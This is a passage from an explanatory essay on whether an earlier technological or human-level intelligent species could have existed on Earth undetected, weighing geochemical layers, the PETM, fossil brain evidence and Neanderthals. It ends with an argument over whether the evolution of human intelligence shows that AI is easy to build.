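Because objects are so hard to find, Schmidt and Frank concentrate on chemical changes, which spread around the world and settle on the sea floor. The best known involves carbon. Plants take up the lighter isotope, carbon-12, slightly more readily than carbon-13, so coal and oil contain less carbon-13 than the air does. Burning them lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air, the sea and the shells that sea creatures make. Geochemists express the change in parts per thousand relative to a standard:

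δ¹³C = (ratio of ¹³C to ¹²C in the sample / ratio in the standard − 1) × 1,000

Humans have released more than 500 billion tonnes of fossil carbon since the mid-eighteenth century, and δ¹³C in the air and surface ocean has fallen by about 1 part per thousand. The resulting warming also changes the oxygen isotopes in shells, by about 0.2 parts per thousand per degree Celsius.

Fertiliser made from nitrogen in the air has altered the nitrogen isotopes in sediments far from any farm. Mining and manufacturing release more lead, chromium, antimony, gold and rare earths than natural processes do, so those metals build up in coastal mud. All of these changes can also occur naturally.

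Plastics and other synthetic compounds would be more distinctive. Living things build many molecules in only one of two mirror-image forms, whereas most factory processes make both, so an even mixture hints at an artificial origin. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, caution that natural processes can also produce such mixtures. They also suggest looking for PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in nonstick pans. Nobody knows how long most of these substances remain detectable in ocean sediment.

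A nuclear war would leave some of the most durable evidence. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years and curium-247 one of about 15 million, so about 62 percent of the plutonium and 8 percent of the curium would remain after 56 million years. Exploding stars are the only known natural source of plutonium-244, and very little of it reaches Earth.

Natural processes can produce isotope ratios that look artificial. In 1972 scientists found uranium at Oklo in Gabon that resembled spent reactor fuel, because it had unusually little of the isotope that undergoes fission. The ore had formed a natural reactor about 2 billion years ago, when uranium was richer in that isotope, though some people speculated about a lost civilisation. Vidal and colleagues point out that a much younger reactor of this kind would be hard to explain naturally.

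The layer containing all this evidence will be thin. Deep-sea sediment builds up at a few centimetres per thousand years at best, so three centuries of industry amount to about one centimetre. According to *"Natural" fibers in lakes* (2026), the International Commission on Stratigraphy has rejected a proposal to recognise a human epoch, the Anthropocene, but the physical layer exists with or without that recognition. A longer-lived civilisation would have more time to leave traces, but it would probably have to pollute less to last. Schmidt and Frank therefore suspect that a very long-lived civilisation might leave little more than a short-lived one.

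### The warming of 56 million years ago

The Palaeocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), a sudden global warming about 56 million years ago, made Schmidt suspicious. The table compares it with the present, using mostly Schmidt and Frank's figures.

| Evidence | Industrial era so far | PETM |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon isotopes | δ¹³C down by about 1 part per thousand | Down by more than 3 |
| Temperature | Up by about 1 °C when they wrote | Up by 5 to 7 °C |
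| Ocean | More acidic, so shells dissolve more easily | Fewer shells preserved in the upper ocean |
| Metals | More chromium, lead, antimony and others | More chromium, vanadium, zinc and molybdenum |
| Soil erosion | Greatly increased | Increased in many places, with mixed evidence for a global rise |
| Synthetic compounds and plastics | Widespread | None reported |
| Length of the carbon release | About 300 years | Perhaps under 5,000 years |

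Almost all the known changes run in the same direction and are of comparable size. This does not necessarily point to an earlier technological species, because any large release of carbon from organic matter would cause most of them. Volcanic activity is a possible natural cause, since magma was rising into rocks rich in organic matter at about that time and could have driven out carbon dioxide or methane. Schmidt and Frank list other events with similar features, including several between 183 and 93 million years ago when much of the ocean lost its oxygen.

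Carbon seems to have been released more slowly in these warmings than it is today. *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012) estimates that the release took several thousand years. The upper estimates for the PETM correspond to about 3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, according to *Oceanic and atmospheric methane cycling in the cGENIE Earth system model* (2020), whereas burning fossil fuels now releases about 10 billion. Centauri Dreams' *Civilization Before Homo Sapiens?* (2018) says that none of the known spikes is sharp enough for an industrial civilisation.

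A sharper spike might not still look sharp after 56 million years, because worms and other burrowers stir roughly the top ten centimetres of the sea floor. If sediment builds up at three centimetres per thousand years, they mix over 3,000 years of mud, and a release that took 300 years would look much slower than it was. Dating is also uncertain. *Solar system chaos and the Paleocene-Eocene boundary age* (2019) estimates that the main phase of the PETM lasted 170,000 years, give or take 30,000, compared with an earlier estimate of 94,000. In 2013 Morgan Schaller and a colleague interpreted bands in a New Jersey clay as yearly layers and concluded that the carbon had entered the air in about 13 years, but critics replied that drilling had made the bands.

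The long duration of the PETM does not rule out a brief industrial cause, because the planet takes more than 100,000 years to remove a large pulse of carbon. However, in one detailed core from the New Jersey shelf, warming began about 3,000 years before the main release of light carbon. If burning fuel had caused the warming, the carbon should have come first. This is evidence against an industrial cause, though it comes from a single region.

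Schmidt and Frank propose two lines of research. Chemists could find out which industrial by-products survive in ocean sediment for millions of years, especially those from common plastics. Geologists could search the sediments of past warmings for odd elements and compounds, and check whether metals or biological productivity rose more than natural weathering would explain. If they found an anomaly with no natural explanation, it would make sense to look for a candidate species among the fossils. Schmidt and Frank warn against inferring a civilisation just because there is no other explanation, since we could imagine a civilisation whose habits fit any data. Paddison reports that nobody seems to have taken up the call for a deeper investigation.

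### Mines, fuel and misplaced animals

An industrial species would also have depleted fuels and metal ores. Readers of Schmidt's blog post pointed out that our industrial revolution ran on coal about 300 million years old, which suggests that no earlier species had burned it. They also expected any civilisation after ours to find the easily reached iron, copper and tin gone, although another reader replied that our scrapyards and cities would make excellent ores.

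The argument from coal is good but incomplete. Coal that lies near the surface today may have been far too deep to mine 56 million years ago, and erosion has removed many of the seams that were then within reach. Traces of a deep mine are more likely to survive. The tunnels would fill with mud or collapse, but they would still cut across the natural layers in straight lines. Modern miners have followed coal seams for thousands of kilometres without reporting such tunnels.

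Animal fossils provide another test. Humans have carried rats, cats, horses and rabbits to nearly every habitable landmass, and palaeontologists of the far future will find their fossils appearing abruptly in places where they had no ancestors. Something similar happened at the PETM, when early horses, primates and other mammals appeared suddenly across North America, Europe and Asia. But land connections between those continents can explain this, and horses did not reach Australia until Europeans shipped them there. The extinctions don't match well either. Humans have harmed large land animals most, while the PETM killed off 30 to 50 percent of the species groups of foraminifera (tiny shelled organisms) on the sea floor. An earlier civilisation need not have transported the same animals or hunted the same prey, but it would have had to avoid both habits to fit what palaeontologists have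 found.

Zalasiewicz is confident there was no earlier civilisation as wasteful and energy-intensive as ours. That seems right for roughly the last 170 million years, for which geologists have deep-sea sediments from many parts of the world. The case is weaker for earlier periods, because geologists must rely on scattered rocks on the continents. It is also weaker for a small or frugal industrial society that ran on water power and lasted a few centuries.

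### Traces elsewhere in the Solar System

In *Prior Indigenous Technological Species*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2017) extended the question to other planets. He thinks geologists would probably have noticed if a species with an impact like ours had lived on Earth within the last few hundred million years. But over billions of years, plate movements would destroy almost all the evidence. If the species had travelled in space, its remains might last longer away from Earth.

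Mars has an ancient surface, but wind and dust would wear down or bury anything left on it. The Moon has no weather, but small meteorites slowly grind up anything exposed, over millions of years or more. Wright therefore considers buried structures on Mars, the Moon and asteroids the best prospects, along with objects in the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The surfaces of icy moons are too young to preserve old traces. Venus may once have been habitable and could have had its own technological species, but lava may since have covered its entire surface.

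Researchers have examined very little of the Solar System closely enough to find such remains, so not having found any is weak evidence that none exist. Wright argues that if someone did find an alien-looking artifact, its makers might have come from Earth, Mars or Venus rather than from another star. He does not argue that any such artifacts exist.

### What would farmers leave?

An earlier species that farmed but never industrialised would also count against the hard-paths hypothesis. Suppose that such a species farmed for 12,000 years, as humans have, and then died out. At three centimetres per thousand years, deep-sea mud from that period would be about 36 centimetres thick, much thicker than the industrial layer. Burrowing animals would not blur it beyond recognition, but it would contain less evidence of the species than an industrial layer would.

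Clearing forests for farming washes more soil into rivers and changes the mix of pollen, but so do droughts, fires and shifts in climate. Vidal and colleagues suggest looking for disturbances in the nitrogen cycle from large-scale agriculture, but the strongest such signal today comes from artificial fertiliser. William Ruddiman argued in 2003 that our own early forest clearing had begun to raise carbon dioxide about 8,000 years ago, but other researchers attribute the rise to the oceans. They disagree even though they can study air bubbles in ice from that time, which will never be possible for the Eocene.

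Objects might leave better traces. Fired pottery is hard, abundant and unlike anything that animals make, and a sherd in an old riverbed could last as long as a fossil bone. Softer materials usually decay, although *"Natural" fibers in lakes* describes textile fibres that survived in a 150-year record from lake mud. Early metalworkers would also leave slag and worked-out ores, which Wright thinks geologists might be able to identify for millions of years. But pre-industrial people were few and lived mostly on land that later eroded. Someone might find a sherd from 10 million years ago if the farmers had spread across several continents, but probably not if they had lived in one valley.

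### Tool or broken stone?

Stone lasts longer than pottery, and a species can make a great many tools from it. Robert Foley and Marta Mirazón Lahr estimated in 2015 that the Messak Settafet, a plateau in Libya, had about 75 stone artifacts per square metre. Human ancestors had been dropping them there for hundreds of thousands of years. A toolmaking species that was as widespread and lasted as long would also leave many tools in the ground, so part of the difficulty is recognizing them.

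The oldest known stone tools that archaeologists attribute to the human lineage come from Lomekwi in Kenya. Sonia Harmand and colleagues described them in 2015 and dated them to 3.3 million years ago, making them about 700,000 years older than any found before. There are around 150 pieces, some weighing as much as 15 kilograms. The makers seem to have either struck the stones against an anvil or held them on one and hit them with another stone. Some researchers question whether all the pieces came from the layer that Harmand's team dated.

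Archaeologists identify such tools by how the stone broke. A hard blow near the edge of a suitable stone detaches a flake with a bulge below the point of impact and leaves a matching hollow in the remaining stone, or core. Several hollows in a row suggest that someone aimed the blows. At Lomekwi, one flake fits back onto the core it came from.

Monkeys can produce much of this by accident. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that wild capuchins in Brazil smash stones together and sometimes lick the dust. The blows detach sharp flakes with the same bulges and hollows, occasionally several from one core, but the researchers never saw a capuchin use a flake. Macaques in Thailand leave similar debris when they crack nuts. A pile of flakes therefore does not prove that the animal that made them intended to, let alone that it could reason like a human.

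Some supposed tools were not made by any animal. In 1867 the French priest Louis Bourgeois presented chipped flints from beds many millions of years old as evidence of ancient toolmakers, and collectors later found thousands of similar "eoliths" elsewhere. The debate over them lasted for decades. In 1905 Marcellin Boule showed that flints tumbling in the mixing tanks of a cement works came out looking much the same.

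Archaeologists now accept very old tools partly because they know of a plausible maker. Fossils of human relatives occur near Lomekwi in rocks of similar age. If the same stones had been found beside dinosaur bones, most geologists would have attributed them to a river or a rockfall. They would have had good reason to, given the history of eoliths, naturally chipped stones that were once mistaken for tools. So a real Cretaceous toolmaker could remain unrecognised even if its tools survived.

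The archaeological record of living toolmakers is also short. The oldest known chimpanzee tools, which Julio Mercader and colleagues described in 2007, are nut-cracking stones from about 4,300 years ago. Chimpanzees may have been cracking nuts for far longer, but nobody has found older evidence. Wood lasts only in exceptional conditions. The oldest known wooden structure, two notched logs at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, is about 476,000 years old.

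The table gives rough ages beyond which a search would probably fail, although a lucky find could be much older.

| Level of technology | Longest-lasting traces | Probable limit of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wood, leaves and fibre | Pieces in waterlogged ground | About half a million years |
| Chipped stone | Flakes and cores | A few million years, unless there are fossils of a likely maker |
| Farming and pottery | Sherds, changes in pollen and soil | Around 4 million years, or longer if very widespread |
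| Metalworking without industry | Slag, mines, worked-out ores | Several million years |
| Industry: objects | Concrete, plastic, hard alloys | 4 million years according to Schmidt and Frank; tens of millions if Gabbott and Zalasiewicz are right |
| Industry: chemical layer | Isotopes, metals, perhaps synthetic compounds | About 170 million years in the deep sea; up to 400 million in surviving rocks on land |
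| Nuclear weapons or power | Plutonium-244, unnatural isotope ratios | Hundreds of millions of years |
| Bases on the Moon or Mars | Buried structures | Possibly billions of years |

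## Could a species with human-level minds have lived and left no artifacts?

It could have, but fossils make this less likely than the objection suggests. Even a species that made nothing durable could have left fossil bones, and it would probably have had relatives with unusually large brains. Palaeontologists have found no group with unusually large brains from before about 35 million years ago. A lost human-level species is easier to imagine among the recent relatives of today's clever animals, or in a group that rarely fossilises, such as octopuses.

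### Why families matter more than species

Most species that ever lived have no known fossils. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, and it may live only in one forest or on one island where bones rarely get buried. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, accepts this but argues that the fossil record is good enough to trace the history of families and larger groups. A family contains many species, spread over more land and more time, so people are likely to find fossils of at least one of them.

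A human-level species would probably not be the only large-brained member of its family. Selection enlarges brains in small steps, so the species would have had ancestors with brains of intermediate size, and some of those ancestors would have had other descendants. Even if no *Homo sapiens* skull had fossilised, we would still know from the skulls of *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals that brains in this family had grown unusually large.

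Suppose a lost species had *k* relatives with clearly enlarged brains, and palaeontologists had a 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the finds are independent, the chance that they have missed every relative is 0.9^k, which is about 12 percent for 20 relatives and 0.5 percent for 50.

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, and it may be too high. A tooth is often enough to name a species, but it doesn't show how large the brain was. If only one find in ten includes a usable braincase, the chance per species falls to 1 percent, and the argument becomes much weaker.

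| Large-brained relatives | Chance of missing all, at 10% each | Chance of missing all, at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% |

The number of relatives could also be small. Many of the groups in Vermeij's count, which Mills and colleagues cite, had five or fewer species. The count leaves out groups with no fossils, which were probably even smaller.

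The formula also assumes that each relative is found or missed independently. But relatives tend to live in similar places, so palaeontologists may miss them together. The ancestors of chimpanzees, for example, seem to have lived mostly in wet forests, where bones decay quickly, and nobody described a chimpanzee fossil until 2005, when Sally McBrearty and Nina Jablonski reported a few teeth about half a million years old. If there is a one-in-five chance that an entire group lived in places like that, the chance of missing the whole group stays above 20 percent, however many species it had.

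Even so, palaeontologists have found many fossils of other apes, so they would know that large-brained primates had lived in Africa even if they had never found a chimpanzee tooth. The argument from relatives works best for a widespread family that lasted for tens of millions of years. It works badly for a short-lived branch with a small range, and hardly at all for animals without bones.

### What the skulls show

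Schmidt and Frank suggested looking for "antecedents", meaning fossil species whose descendants might have gone on to build a civilisation. To test the Silurian hypothesis, Mussini looked for extinct groups that show a build-up of large brains, social life and tool use. The test also applies to species without technology, because their large brains would still be evidence of intelligence.

The table gives the EQs that Mussini collected, with the human figure for comparison.

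| Animal | When it lived | EQ |
|---|---|---|
| *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals | About 255 million years ago | 0.52 |
| Last common ancestor of whales and hippos | More than 50 million years ago | 0.47 |
| *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants | About 35 million years ago | 0.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living whales | About 35 million years ago | 1.4 |
| Sicilian dwarf elephant | About half a million years ago | About 4 |
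| Dolphins | Today | 4 to 5 |
| Humans | Today | About 7 |

**Troodontid dinosaurs** are the most popular candidates. They were small, birdlike hunters that may have had grasping arms, and they had the largest brains for their body size of any dinosaurs apart from birds. In 1982 Dale Russell and Ron Séguin made a model of an upright, large-headed "dinosauroid" to show what troodontids' descendants might have looked like if the dinosaurs had survived. But troodontids' brains were about as large for their body size as those of chickens and ostriches, and they show no sustained growth before the extinction 66 million years ago. Birds with comparable brains took tens of millions of years more to evolve into crows and parrots.

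**Pterosaurs**, the flying reptiles of the dinosaur age, had large brains for reptiles. Most of the extra size was in regions that handle vision and balance, and Mussini puts their EQs below those of all living birds. But according to a later review by Kai Caspar and others, pterosaur forebrains also grew markedly, and their body weights are too uncertain to calculate a reliable EQ.

**Ichthyosaurs** looked much like dolphins, but their brains were reptilian in size and structure, again with enlarged regions for vision and movement. Part of the braincase never turned to bone, so its volume is hard to measure. Mussini also rejects Mark McMenamin's proposal that a giant, intelligent Triassic "Kraken" arranged ichthyosaur bones into patterns. The bones' positions have simpler explanations, and the octopus line had probably not yet evolved complex brains.

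Frank speculated that one of the **Palaeocene mammals**, which lived in the first ten million years after the dinosaurs' extinction, might have built a short-lived civilisation. However, mammals' bodies grew first, and their brains began to catch up only about 10 million years later. Early primates mostly had smaller brains for their size than any living lemur or tarsier. Mammal brains had barely begun to grow by the warming of 56 million years ago, which is also a reason to doubt that a mammal civilisation caused it.

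***Kawingasaurus*** is the best candidate from before the dinosaurs. Its EQ was three times that of other early relatives of mammals, and it independently evolved a structure like the mammalian neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain). But its EQ of 0.52 is well below the average for mammals today, and it seems to have used the structure mainly to find its way underground. Its tree-climbing relative *Suminia* had grasping feet but no sign of an unusual brain.

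Mussini concludes that humans are probably the first species on Earth capable of building a civilisation. The evidence is strongest for groups with many good skulls, such as mammals. It is weaker for birds, because the oldest fossils from the crow family are mostly fragments of limbs, and parrot fossils are too scarce to show how parrot brains evolved. Researchers know that crows and parrots are clever from testing living ones. If both groups had died out a few million years ago, researchers might never have suspected this from their fossils.

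### How far can brain size mislead?

Relative brain size tracks intelligence to some extent. Across very different animals, it correlates with tool use, social living and the ability to solve new problems. A braincase also sets an upper limit on brain size. The main doubt is how much intelligence a brain of that size could support.

Birds show that a small brain can hold many neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of a raven's brain that corresponds to our cerebral cortex, in a whole brain weighing about 14 grams. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at the raven's density an animal could have that many in a brain of roughly 190 grams. A 50-kilogram animal with a brain that size would have an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 1.2, which is ordinary for a mammal. Density usually falls as brains grow, so the real brain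 would have to be larger. Even a 190-gram brain would require an extraordinarily large braincase for a dinosaur of that weight.

We can only partly judge from living animals how likely it is that some extinct group had densely packed neurons that nobody knows about. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, compared living reptiles, birds and mammals. They found that as few as four major changes in the relation between brain size and neuron number, over more than 300 million years, could explain the differences. Such changes therefore seem rare, but the study's data could not show a change in a group that left no living descendants.

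Extinct human relatives also show that an ape-sized brain does not rule out abilities beyond those of living apes. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres, less than half the size of ours. With a body of about 45 kilograms, its EQ would have been between 3 and 4, about half of ours. Its discoverers say that it buried its dead, which would suggest a surprisingly human mind, but other researchers dispute the evidence. The evidence is stronger for *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, which had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres and whose bones archaeologists found with stone tools. Neither species shows that a brain this small could support reasoning as general as ours.

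Octopuses have no skull to measure, and their soft bodies fossilise only in exceptional conditions, so Mussini compares living species. The nautilus, which still has the shell that the ancestors of octopuses lost, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The vampire squid, a closer relative of octopuses, has a fairly small, smooth brain. Only some octopuses, mostly coastal species, have the folded brains that go with more complex behaviour. The simplest explanation is that octopus intelligence evolved recently, probably as fish became more dangerous and octopuses moved into complex sea-floor habitats.

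This is good evidence about the ancestors of living octopuses, but not about branches that died out. A group of highly intelligent, soft-bodied animals could have evolved from an early octopus and vanished 80 million years ago without affecting any of these comparisons. The fossil test can't exclude such a group either. The main reasons to doubt that one existed are that no living relative comes close to human-level cognition and that most octopuses die too young to teach or learn much.

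### The argument over *Tyrannosaurus*

The most public dispute about fossil intelligence concerns *Tyrannosaurus rex*. In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2023) estimated the animal's brain mass from the volume of its braincase, then used that to estimate the number of neurons in its telencephalon, the front part of the brain. She arrived at more than 3 billion, about as many as a baboon has, according to Discover Magazine (2024). Because the animal may have lived 40 years or more, she suggested it might have had time to learn to solve problems or even use tools.

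The estimate assumes that the brain filled its case and that *Tyrannosaurus* packed its neurons as densely as a bird does. Sciworthy reports that Herculano-Houzel acknowledged the first assumption could make the figure too high. The brain fills only 31 to 42 percent of the case in living crocodilians, but nearly all of it in some birds. Science News Explores' *Just how brainy was a T. rex?* explains that she chose bird densities because the relation between brain and body size in the dinosaur's group looked more like that of early bird families.

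In *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues rejected both the estimate and the method. They called neuron counts "flawed proxies" for intelligence and behaviour in extinct animals, and recommended combining several kinds of evidence instead.

In *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025) then used *Tyrannosaurus* to test a better statistical method. Their model accounts for a species' position on the family tree as well as its brain size. Assuming that the brain filled 31 percent of the braincase and followed the reptile pattern, they estimated that *Tyrannosaurus* had about 378 million neurons, with a 95 percent range from roughly 100 million to 1.3 billion.

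Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of birds or reptiles as the model. For the same brain mass, the reptile version of one of Gardner and colleagues' simpler equations gives *Tyrannosaurus* about 422 million neurons, while the bird version gives around 2.8 billion, nearly seven times as many. *Tyrannosaurus* falls between the two groups and at the edge of the data for both, so statistics alone can't determine which version to use.

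Thomas Jensen and colleagues later made a different criticism of Caspar's team, based on the "endothermic brain hypothesis". It holds that warm-blooded animals need so much food that they evolved larger brains and better ways to plan their search for it. If dinosaurs were warm-blooded, their minds might have been more like those of birds than those of crocodiles. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) that the fossils don't fit this hypothesis. Many extinct groups seem to have been warm-blooded for tens of millions of years without their brains growing much. In one line of meat-eating dinosaurs, small, primitive brains persisted for about 150 million years. Marked growth seems to have occurred only in the groups that include birds and mammals, and probably in pterosaurs.

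Caspar and colleagues also show why an animal with many neurons need not be intelligent. Body mass explains about 80 percent of the variation in telencephalic neuron numbers among mammals, and about 90 percent among primates, so a big animal should have many neurons regardless of its intelligence. Male southern elephant seals, which are far heavier than females, have brains averaging 1,431 grams, compared with 899 grams for females, but nobody takes this difference as evidence that the males are more intelligent.

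Both critical teams agree that nobody can estimate a Mesozoic dinosaur's neuron count reliably enough to infer how it thought. The highest estimate matters more here than the average, and it is three billion neurons, about a fifth of the number in the human cortex. Even if Herculano-Houzel is right, *Tyrannosaurus* might have matched baboons in intelligence, but nothing in her argument suggests that it could reason like a person.

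### Would a human-level mind evolve in a body that couldn't use it?

The objector imagined a lost species with a mind like ours but no thumbs. Daniel Eth, who helped build the 2021 model of AI-risk arguments, replied that this combination is unlikely to evolve, because the traits behind human civilisation make one another more valuable. Intelligence makes dexterous hands more useful, and vice versa. Eth expects similar feedback loops between intelligence and a long life, a varied diet, language, vocal control, intense social life and cumulative culture.

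To see how such a loop works, suppose that the food an animal gets from tools is its intelligence multiplied by its dexterity, each measured on an arbitrary scale. One more unit of intelligence then brings 10 more units of food to an animal with a dexterity of 10, but only one to an animal with a dexterity of 1. If the brain tissue needed for that unit of intelligence uses 5 units of food, selection will enlarge the brain of the dexterous animal but not the clumsy one, so the clumsy species never becomes highly intelligent.

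Intelligence has other uses, however, and whales and dolphins are the clearest evidence. They have no grasping limbs, but according to Mussini, relative brain size in some members of the dolphin group grew faster over the last 10 million years than it did in the human line. Dealing with companions, rivals and hard-to-catch prey may have been enough to make a better brain an advantage. This partly supports the objection.

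Whales would better support the idea that a species with human-level minds could leave no artifacts if there were reason to think they had reached our level. Eth grants that many whales have more neurons than we do, but notes that their cortex is thin, their neurons are widely spaced and signals travel slowly between them. The high neuron counts are now in doubt too. Caspar and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that whales have more cortical neurons than humans after a new count in a minke whale suggested that previous studies had greatly overestimated the numbers.

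Elephants are a problem for the reply. They have a trunk that can handle unfamiliar objects, they live long and they learn from one another. If the loops were strong, elephants should have become skilled toolmakers, but in the wild they make almost nothing. One possible reason is that an animal that eats grass and bark has little use for tools. In that case, a loop needs both a suitable body and a way of life in which tools are useful to get started.

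The Sicilian dwarf elephant had an EQ of about 4, matured late and lived about as long as humans do. Mussini suggests that it may have combined more of the traits needed for cumulative culture than any other elephant. But dwarfing may explain part of its high EQ, since its body could shrink further than a working brain could. Nobody has found tools that it made, but if it used sticks, they might not have survived.

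Crows fit Eth's account better. New Caledonian crows have bills unusually well suited to holding tools, and the bills may have evolved together with toolmaking, as human hands may have. This feedback loop seems to have worked in crows, though so far it has produced hooked tools rather than anything like human technology. Each extra gram of brain is also a large burden for a flying animal.

So a good grasping organ does not guarantee that intelligence will keep rising, and an animal without one can still become quite intelligent. Eth's reply makes a human-level mind without hands less likely but doesn't rule it out. The most plausible candidate would be a social animal that used its intelligence mainly to communicate and cooperate. A solitary animal without hands is much less plausible, because its intelligence would bring neither the benefits of manipulating objects nor those of cooperation.

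Eth's other argument is about timing. In both birds and mammals, the largest relative brain size has risen gradually over the past 100 million years or more. A human-level species from early in that period would have been far ahead of everything around it, and he can't see when it would have evolved. He accepts that one might have existed, but thinks the evidence is strongly against any outside our own genus.

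### Neanderthals left plenty behind

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a confirmed lost species of human-level intelligence. They separated from our ancestors more than 430,000 years ago and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Their braincases were larger than 1,400 cubic centimetres, and they and we have the largest relative brain sizes of any known species. They made fire, ornaments and multi-part tools, worked bone, and may have carved decorative patterns.

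Nobody knows whether Neanderthals could have developed farming or industry. But Mussini notes that what they made was not fundamentally different from what our own species made before it spread out of Africa. If Neanderthals lacked some human ability, that made little difference to the tools of the time. Neanderthals therefore support half of the objection, because they show that a species can have a mind at least close to ours, live for hundreds of thousands of years and die out without developing a civilisation.

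For a species with hands that lived on dry land, artifacts should usually be easier to find than bones, at least until so much time has passed that nobody would recognise the artifacts. Each individual leaves only one skeleton but may make thousands of tools in a lifetime. Archaeologists have found the remains of several hundred Neanderthals, but vastly more of their stone tools.

The Denisovans, another group of close relatives, show how much archaeologists could miss. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from DNA in a finger bone, but researchers didn't match them to a nearly complete skull, from Harbin in China, until 2025. DNA doesn't survive for tens of millions of years, so a similar species from the Eocene might be known only from a finger bone that no one could identify. Palaeontologists would still have had a good chance of noticing its large-brained relatives, as they did with ours.

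### Where could such a species have lived?

A species with human-level minds is very unlikely to have lived on land before the end of the dinosaurs. The skulls of early mammal relatives and most dinosaurs are far from what a human-level brain seems to require, and even generous assumptions about neuron density put *Tyrannosaurus* no higher than a monkey. Small, birdlike dinosaurs and pterosaurs are somewhat harder to exclude, because their skeletons were delicate and their neurons may have been densely packed. But a species with human-level minds would have needed a series of increasingly intelligent ancestors, and none of the known skulls look like part of such a series.

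A mammal with a human-level mind is very unlikely to have lived in the first 10 million years after the dinosaurs died out. Whales and elephants still had small brains for their body size well after that, so an early branch of either group would have had to evolve a large brain very quickly.

A species with human-level intelligence is harder to rule out in the ancient sea. Marine reptiles and early whales had bones, and the ones that palaeontologists have examined were not unusually intelligent. Soft-bodied animals left almost no direct evidence either way. An intelligent relative of the octopus could have lived at some point in the last 200 million years, but this is easy to suppose only because fossils are lacking.

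An undiscovered species with human-level intelligence would most likely have lived in the last 35 million years or so, when dolphins, monkeys, apes, elephants, crows and parrots were all developing larger brains. An island bird, a forest ape or a small population of dolphins could have evolved greater intelligence than its relatives and died out without leaving a skull that anyone has found. Searching for large-brained relatives can't rule out such a species, because some of them are alive today, and this makes it the strongest form of the objection. But we would learn little from a lost ape about how easily other animals could reach human-level cognition, because it would share most of its evolutionary path with us. A lost crow or dolphin would be much better evidence against the hard-paths hypothesis.

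## Does the evolution of human intelligence show that AI is easy to build?

The evolution of human intelligence does not show that such intelligence evolves easily, because any species able to consider the question would find that its own intelligence had evolved, even if that took extraordinary luck. This weakens the argument that engineers, who can plan, should soon be able to build human-level intelligence because evolution produced it without planning. Evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants still supports part of the argument. It suggests that clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without great luck, but leaves open how much luck is needed to get from a clever animal to a human.

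### The argument and its premises

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought intelligent animals should make engineers just as confident about intelligent machines. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, humans can probably build human-level AI before long.

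Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the argument into smaller steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution could produce it on Earth, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
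4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level AI before long. Premise 1 is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4.

Premise 3 is less certain, because some things are much harder for evolution than for people, and others are the reverse. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern societies. But no engineer has built a machine that can heal itself and reproduce, as a mouse can. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers has to be justified by something other than evolution. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would already expect engineers to solve even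 problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

Premise 2 comes close to denying the hard-paths hypothesis. In Shulman and Bostrom's "Non-hard Intelligence" scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level minds. In their "Hard Intelligence" scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level minds.

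They object that the simple form of the argument ignores an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, had already warned biologists that they could misread the evolutionary record if they ignored this effect.

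Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is evidence that it isn't that hard. We can't reason this way about our own intelligence, because a planet without intelligent life would have nobody on it to notice the absence.

### Does our own existence count as evidence?

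Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about this, and the rules disagree.

Under the **self-sampling assumption** (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The reference class is whatever group you could have belonged to, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings.

Under the **self-indication assumption** (SIA), you should also favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues objected to this assumption.

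Suppose there are two kinds of universe, each with a million planets with life, and you initially consider them equally likely. One in 10 of these planets produces a civilisation in the easy universe, compared with one in 100,000 in the hard universe.

| | Easy universe | Hard universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Share of them that find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
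| Odds under SSA | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under SIA | 10,000 | 1 |

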